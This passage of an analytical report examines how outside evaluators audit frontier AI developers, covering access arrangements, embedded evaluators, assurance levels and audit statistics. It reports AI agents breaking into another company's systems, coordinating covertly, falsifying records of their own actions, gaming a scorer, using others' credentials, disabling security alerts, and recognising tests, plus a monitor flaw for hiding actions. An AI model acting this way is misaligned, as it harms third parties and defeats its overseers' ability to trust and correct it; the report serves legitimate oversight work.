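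In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues defined four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI and placed the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor working at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. They judged that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called on the leading companies to begin trials.

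## What access have outside evaluators of frontier AI obtained?

In January 2026, outside evaluators often saw a frontier model only briefly, just before its release. Brundage and colleagues called that month for trials of deeper audits, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote that evaluators often had limited access, information and time. By the end of the year, Anthropic had given six outside researchers roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four organisations. Both companies did this after their AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had got into other organisations' systems during tests.

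### Testing a model before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, but companies take part by choice. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

AISI tested the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to carry out cyberattacks, and the safeguards meant to stop customers from using that ability. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards for almost any harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every severe cyber jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not properly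 test that version.

The public therefore has independent evidence that the safeguards failed before launch, but only OpenAI's account of whether they work now. OpenAI's claim is also narrow, because even if the launch version blocks every known jailbreak, experts might still find a new one with another six hours of effort. To check for that, AISI would have had to attack the new version afresh. This is difficult because the final version exists only just before launch, when more testing would delay the release.

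Other outsiders review what a developer has written about its own model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI systems might automate AI research. METR's updated review lists the non-public evidence it used: a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to say where its conclusions rest on this evidence. A reviewer with these documents can find a weak argument or an unjustified redaction. But if Anthropic had recorded a test result wrongly, the unredacted report would contain the same mistake.

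### Three researchers at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders from two safety nonprofits study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). No law required OpenAI to give them access, and Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not even trigger mandatory reporting.

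The two sides agreed on seven questions for the researchers to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, but this was also outside the scope.

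METR took no payment, though the three outside researchers used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. They could not query the main model involved in the incident. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model afterward, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The outside researchers also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. OpenAI gave them additional data on several occasions. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

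The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice in August, for a total of six days on site. The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, records of what an agent did and how it reasoned, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, chosen mostly by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack developed.

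To check whether important transcripts were missing, the researchers drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The check compares two records of the same events, but OpenAI supplied both, so it is more likely to catch an accidental gap than a deliberate one. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no evidence to the contrary.

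The researchers could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was two million, the transcripts would contain about two billion words, which would take one person more than 60 years to read full-time. The researchers therefore used AI agents to find patterns and select passages, and checked what they could by hand. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

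The report describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on the test, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. Every case of falsification the researchers found was a small, obvious experiment, but auditors of lending models such as Upstart's do not face this problem at all, because those models cannot tamper with the evidence about themselves.

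OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased other passages. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One redaction they mention concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

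The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's models behave this way. According to The Decoder, a news site, METR had recently said that a full investigation would involve trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, testing whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and checking whether the planned remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

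### A look at the monitoring system

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

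The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. An evaluator who could only send queries to the model would have had little chance of finding these, because they were in the software around the model. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

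OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary could not tell whether anything important was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The case for embedding

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators would work inside the developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment.

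In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, gives three main reasons for embedding evaluators inside AI companies. First, a model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally, long before an outsider would normally test it. The Hugging Face breach happened at this stage. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. If a developer uses a model in 50 internal projects but monitors only 47, no test of the finished model would reveal the other three, but someone with access to the deployment records could find them in an afternoon. Third, models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

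Apollo had an interest in the outcome, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument is still convincing, and the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system support it. Apollo conceded that embedding might achieve little if evaluators had too few resources or if developers ignored their findings when making decisions.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first company to give an outside evaluator employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with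 METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models act as their developers intend).

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Days earlier, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

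Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

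SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after this review.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. METR may well have similar access, but it lacks the authority behind those inspectors. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspector, and the regulator can order it to correct what the inspector finds. METR can publish a criticism, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. Upstart, by contrast, had promised in its contract to adopt the Monitor's recommendations.

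### OpenAI's four assessors

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its pilot assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms in more detail:

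| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) | METR sets its own priorities within this run; a separate assessment of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
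| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the best documented. Its researchers will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can consult code, training data, logs and intermediate model versions, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold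 information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

Apollo may interview employees whom OpenAI has approved, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this if it confirmed it from logs. If Apollo had no logs and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits its conclusions.

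Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. This right is valuable because each refusal somewhat damages a company's reputation. But a reader who learns that OpenAI would not confirm something about its monitoring still cannot tell whether the monitor was off for a week or an hour.

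Critics compared these terms with what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

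OpenAI's terms do not amount to employee-like access, even allowing for some restrictions on sensitive material. An employee would not normally need permission to talk to most colleagues. More importantly, thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can report on Anthropic's practices, but at OpenAI it will examine only a single training run, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote was less than METR had proposed. The assessments are still worth having, because no test of a finished model could answer Apollo's questions about training and internal use.

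### Are embedded evaluators independent?

In all of these arrangements, the developer decided which evaluators to admit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and that it gives different assessors very different amounts of time and access. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Different terms can be reasonable for different tasks, but a developer that can negotiate with each evaluator separately can also favour those that ask for less. Upstart's critics had accepted its auditor before the work began, but nobody had that role at OpenAI or Anthropic.

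Evaluators differ in whether they take payment from developers. METR's policy is to take no money from them for independent assessments, although it accepts free credits to run its experiments. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will carry out evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding anyone with other significant business ties to the developer. That objection seems right, because a critical report could cost Accenture much more than its evaluation fee.

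Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles consulting more than auditing.

An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on a developer's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Raji and colleagues' evidence on repeat factory inspections suggests that such pressure may grow with each engagement.

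Employees may feel pressure too. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who saw the dispute may be more careful with evaluators, even in interviews OpenAI has approved.

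Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between a developer and an auditor. OpenAI's protocols include sections on conflicts of interest and these waiting periods. Terms are still not standard, since Anthropic's tiers differ from OpenAI's four agreements.

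### What level of assurance does this provide?

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust and how much of the company the auditor examines:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
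| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access for higher-level and broader audits. Besides interviews and internal documents, this can include model internals, training processes and records of how the company uses its computing power. The paper's many contributors include people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if developers adopted the scheme. But the paper recommends an official body to oversee auditors and revoke the accreditation of poor ones, which would constrain those organisations.

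On this scale, the Hugging Face review probably belongs near AAL-1. The researchers had deep access to transcripts, but OpenAI set the period and supplied all the data, and the review did not cover the company's wider practices. OpenAI's November pilots go deeper into particular models and training runs but do not cover the company as a whole. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, since METR's staff can use internal systems directly and report on Anthropic's practices as well as its models. Whether it reaches that level will depend on what they examine.

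Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction. No single evaluator covers all of these risks. OpenAI's four pilots concentrate on unintended behaviour, and SecureBio's review at Anthropic adds one kind of misuse. A company could therefore give several capable evaluators access and still have no outsider checking how well it protects its models from theft or how its chatbot affects lonely users.

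## Which audit methods still work at the scale of frontier AI?

An outside evaluator working inside a frontier developer still needs a way to test the model. The Monitor's methods at Upstart relied on conditions found in lending: a defined decision, one measurable outcome, past cases with known results, a comparison group, an alternative model that could be trained, and a version that stayed the same long enough to test. Most of these conditions hold when a company uses a frontier model for one narrow task, but few hold when people use it for whatever they like.

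| What a lending audit needs | Frontier model doing one task, such as screening loans | Frontier model in open-ended use |
|---|---|---|
| A defined decision | Carries over: the prompt can demand "approve" or "refuse" | Fails: each request is different |
| One measurable outcome | Carries over: the borrower repays or does not | In part: code runs or fails, but advice has no single measure |
| Past cases with known results | Carries over, except for rejected applicants | Fails for rare, severe harms |
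| A comparison group | Carries over, and is easier to create | In part: the auditor can vary the user but not cover every use |
| A retrained alternative | In part: the bank can change the prompt or adjust a copy | In part: altered copies can replace some retraining |
| A version that holds still | In part: the bank can keep one version | Mostly fails: tools, instructions and models keep changing |

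### A language model as a loan officer

A bank can get a defined decision from a general-purpose model by asking for one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave commercial language models the details of 1,000 real mortgage applications, including income, debts and property value. They restricted the models' answers to a 1 or 0 for whether to approve the loan and an interest rate from a list between 3 and 10 percent. An auditor can test a model restricted in this way much as the Monitor tested Upstart's.

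The researchers also compared GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates with payment records up to September 2024 for another 1,000 mortgages, all from 2022. About 10 percent of the borrowers had fallen at least 30 days behind. When the suggested rate was one standard deviation higher, the share of borrowers who fell behind was 5.9 percentage points higher. For the rates lenders had charged, the figure was 2.7 points. But the suggested rate added little once the researchers accounted for credit scores, so it was predictive mainly because it reflected the credit score in the prompt. Like Upstart's records, these covered only approved loans, so they lacked outcomes for rejected applicants.

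General-purpose models are not necessarily good at predicting credit risk. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, 2025) compared a conventional model built from decision trees with three small language models on a set of loans with known outcomes. The conventional model reached an AUROC of 0.73, while the language models reached 0.61 to 0.67. The comparison matters here mainly because it shows that the same test and measure can be used for both kinds of model.

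The Monitor had to estimate the race of Upstart's applicants, but an auditor of a language model can create a comparison group more easily, by submitting the same application twice and changing only the stated race. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with otherwise identical applications, and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. When only the applicant's name suggested their race, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approvals and 0.10 points for interest rates.

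Newer models do better on tests of this kind. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated candidates, accepted or refused them, or ranked them in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups. Because one or two would probably look significant by chance, they applied a stricter standard of significance, which none of the 36 met.

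They also planted artificial disparities in some of the data to test whether their method would find them. It recovered large disparities well but small ones unreliably. In lending, their ranking test could have missed a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported. Any auditor could run the same check to show how much confidence a finding of "no disparity" deserves.

### What a name swap leaves out

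A name swap tests for disparate treatment but does not measure disparate impact, because it gives both groups identical finances, while real applicants' finances differ between groups. In Bowen and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates averaging 0.30 points higher for the Black borrowers among the 1,000 real loans, even when the prompt did not mention race. Adjusting for credit score and debts, which the Monitor had declined to do, removed most of that gap. To calculate an adverse impact ratio, an auditor still needs data on the bank's actual applicants.

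Audits can also examine steps before the final decision. A bank may use a language model to read documents long before anyone approves or refuses the loan. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models on mortgage paperwork, asked seven models which deposits in a bank statement might have come from abroad. The models flagged 15.7 percent of deposits from people with English names. When the senders were companies, the models flagged those with non-English names more often than those with English names, by 65 percentage points on average. An applicant whose deposits are flagged could face more questions and delays, and a test of the approval decision alone would miss this.

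*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and direction of the measured bias could change depending on which cue signaled the same group, so a model that treats names equally may still respond to dialect.

A model can also treat two groups equally in its decisions while representing them differently internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The model's decisions showed no bias, but the average difference between its internal activations for the two groups grew through most of its layers. When the researchers multiplied this difference and added it back in a middle layer, they could reverse nearly all the decisions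 in one direction. Intervening in the other direction had much less effect, and another model, Qwen2.5, showed the opposite pattern.

The researchers added the difference at up to 40 times its natural size, so this result does not show that Gemma would discriminate in normal use. Their other results are more worrying for a bank. When a second language model rewrote the prompt, some of its wordings produced significant bias against Black applicants. Fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters, about one in two million, also made Gemma consistently biased. A bank that passes an audit and then changes its prompt or fine-tunes its model should therefore test again.

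### What retraining would cost

The Monitor trained many versions of Upstart's model to look for a less discriminatory alternative. A common rule of thumb shows why an auditor cannot do this with a frontier model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Gemma-3-12B has 12 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 8.6 × 10²³ operations. Training would take about 600,000 processor-hours and cost about $1.2 million if each processor performed 400 trillion useful operations a second and rented for $2 an hour. That is expensive but possible for a model from a family that Google describes as lightweight.

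A model with 20 times the parameters and three times the data would need 60 times the computing, or $72 million for one run. A search through 100 candidates would cost $7.2 billion. These figures are illustrative, since the leading developers seldom publish the real ones. The figures also leave out staff, failed runs and the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Even if they were ten times too high, no auditor could afford the search.

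For a narrow task, the auditor can often change the prompt instead. When Bowen and colleagues added the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision", the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60 percent. This resembles a search for a less discriminatory alternative but takes almost no work. The auditor would still have to check that the new prompt predicts repayment as well as the old one. The fix may also fail on another model.

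To investigate questions about training, an auditor could ask for copies of the model that the developer saved during training. *EvalDetectBench*, a 2026 study of whether models recognise tests, cites an example from Anthropic in which the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. An auditor with the saved copies could find out when such a change began and ask what the developer was training the model to do then. The copies would not show what a differently trained model would have done.

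An auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model, or suppress one of its internal signals, and see whether its behaviour changes. This costs far less than retraining, but it requires white-box access or a developer willing to run the experiment. Because it tests a modified version of the existing model, it can't establish how the model would have behaved if the developer had left certain data out of training.

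### Keeping the version still

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Customers who reach a model through the developer's servers have less control. Vohra and Ravikiran could not guarantee that every model would repeat its answers exactly, even with randomness set to zero.

In open-ended use, a model's tools and instructions can change even if its weights do not. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that may change at any time. This is a sensible replacement for a single audit of a fixed model, but auditors would need to keep their access after they report.

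### When no past record exists

A person may ask a chatbot for a recipe, a diagnosis and code, and auditors can't score all three against a single outcome. Harm can also build up over a conversation. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may miss what a model does as a conversation develops.

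Agents are harder to audit because some misbehaviour can appear only in certain surroundings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI used AI agents to search for misbehaviour by its models. The search found that some models had used other people's credentials to finish a task, and others had removed checks that blocked their progress. In an earlier case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied the instruction to security alerts too and turned them off. A test environment without other people's credentials or security alerts could not have revealed the credential misuse or the disabled alerts.

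The hardest harms to audit for are severe ones that happen rarely or have never happened. About 100 of the 1,000 borrowers in Bowen and colleagues' sample fell behind, which is enough to learn from. But if a failure occurs once in a million uses, 1,000 records will almost certainly contain none.

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

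(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If each trial is an agent task that costs $5 to run, the trials in the last row would cost $15 million. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need over a million more trials to support the same claim.

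The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. Rewording one request a thousand times does not produce a thousand independent trials, and someone trying to misuse the model will not choose requests at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges more generally, in its alignment section, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

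### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a credit formula, a language model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being audited. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. A 2025 study that Li and colleagues cite found AUROCs of up to 0.83 on a different set of transcripts, and 0.95 where the model was using tools.

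These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked directly. They may rarely do so unprompted, and Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

Fairness audits face the same difficulty. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. They may not have been hiding a preference, because they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. Either way, a test this obvious could not reveal their preferences. When the researchers also varied the quality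 of the applications, only 2 percent of the answers mentioned a test.

A model's recognition that it was being tested has already stopped one outside assessment. Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *igor ivanov s shortform*, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator declining to issue an assessment for this reason.

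Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The same paper cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. By contrast, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, and Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

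Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Opus 4.6 associates with recognising a test. As thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse. This could mean that ordinary tests make the model look safer than it is. Or suspicion could help it spot dangerous requests, in which case it would be suspicious of them in real use too.

A test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's researchers tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behavior in similar situations in real programming work. According to Infobae, the models' output described the situation as a test in 57 to 84 percent of the test runs and 5 to 24 percent of the real cases. Yet the models respected the warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test.

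The models succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly identified the test's purpose, but only 23 percent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. The tests only approximately matched real cases, but the result is a good reason not to assume that recognizing a test always makes a model look better than it is.

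A clean result is weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above 0.1 percent. But if the model recognised 80 percent of the trials and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in real use, only 600 trials count as evidence, and the limit rises to 0.5 percent. If it recognised them all, the trials set no limit on failures in real use. An audit report should therefore state how often the model recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute already examines both behaviour and recognition. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real deployment.

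### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being informative once every model passes it. Bowen and colleagues encountered this with Meta's smaller Llama 3 model, which approved every mortgage application they gave it, so no racial gap in approvals could appear. But it suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, so the approval results alone would have been misleading.

Tests of misbehaviour can stop being informative in the same way. Peralice's group was building a benchmark that gave models tempting opportunities to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs overall, against about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But almost every environment gave a rate near zero, and only two still produced much cheating. The model also cheated on a separate task with exploitable flaws, and peralice concluded that it lied and overclaimed about as often as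 Opus 5.5. Its low score may therefore reflect the choice of environments more than the model's honesty.

A test of dangerous abilities can measure a model's upper limit only if some of the tasks are too hard for the model. Suppose a suite contains 50 hacking tasks, the hardest of which takes an expert ten hours. If a model solves 20 of them, the auditor can measure its limit, but if it solves all 50, the auditor cannot tell whether it could also do a task that takes an expert 20 hours, or 200. If the next version also solves all 50, comparing the two scores will show no increase in danger, even if the new version is much more capable.

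Replacing the tasks is slow, and harder tasks take experts longer to write and check. OpenAI found that a test setting can also look artificial to one generation of models after seeming realistic to the previous one, because more capable models notice small inconsistencies in the replies from simulated tools.

### How scale helps the auditor

Scale also gives auditors of frontier AI some advantages. An auditor can, at little cost, have a language model judge the same loan application thousands of times under different names, which no human loan officer would do, and then rerun the test on every new version. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor who is refused access to a model's internals could bargain for more queries and computing power instead.

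Automated auditors can also search for failures, using what they learn from each attempt to choose the next. Such a search may find in an afternoon a failure that random sampling would miss in a million trials. But if the search finds nothing, the 3/n formula does not apply, because the attempts were not a random sample. An auditor therefore needs searches to find severe failures and random samples to estimate how common ordinary ones are.

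More queries reduce chance errors but don't fix a badly designed test, and they can make auditors more confident in a wrong result. Vohra and Ravikiran at first seemed to find that rewording their instructions reversed the models' treatment of Black applicants. They then noticed that the two groups had received different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01 on a five-point scale.

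A developer's records of real use are the closest equivalent to a lender's repayment records. OpenAI used anonymised records of this kind in its study of warnings. An auditor could ask for a random sample, which would avoid most of the problem of recognition and could supply millions of trials. Such records exist only after people have started using a model, and they contain private conversations, so the auditor would probably have to work on the developer's premises. They also show only what happened within the session, so if a model gave someone bad medical advice, the record would not show whether the person followed it.

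## Who can insist on access when there are few developers?

Auditors can't use a method that works on a frontier model unless the developer gives them access. Upstart opened its model after two advocacy organisations offered not to sue. A customer can also demand an audit before buying, and a government can require one by law. A customer's leverage depends on how many other customers the vendor has and how many other vendors the customer could choose.

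### Three markets for models

| | EAB | Upstart | A frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | More than 500 institutions | Its partner banks | A very large number of companies and individuals |
| Models | A separate one for each client | One for all the banks | A few general models for everyone |
| What one audit covers | One college's model, and the method behind all of them | The predictions for every bank, but not each bank's limits | The model and the developer's procedures, but not each customer's instructions and tools |
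| Whose refusal to buy would hurt | Several colleges acting together | A bank that makes many of the loans, or the investors who fund them | Governments and the largest companies |

EAB trains each model on one client's records, so an auditor who found that the Wisconsin–Milwaukee model exaggerated the risk for Black students would not know whether the Houston model did too. But the models share a method, so if EAB calculated its Estimated Skills variable wrongly, the mistake would probably affect every college whose model uses it. One auditor could examine the shared parts once, and each college could then compare its own students' scores with those students' outcomes.

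At Upstart, one examination of the predictions served every bank, but the Monitor's findings on approvals came from the limits of only one.

An audit of a frontier developer has the widest effect, because if the auditor finds a flaw in a model's safeguards, one repair can protect every customer. But a bank may use the same model to screen loans and a college may use it to advise students, under instructions the auditor has never seen, so both would still have to test their own uses.

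### Who pays for an audit that helps everyone?

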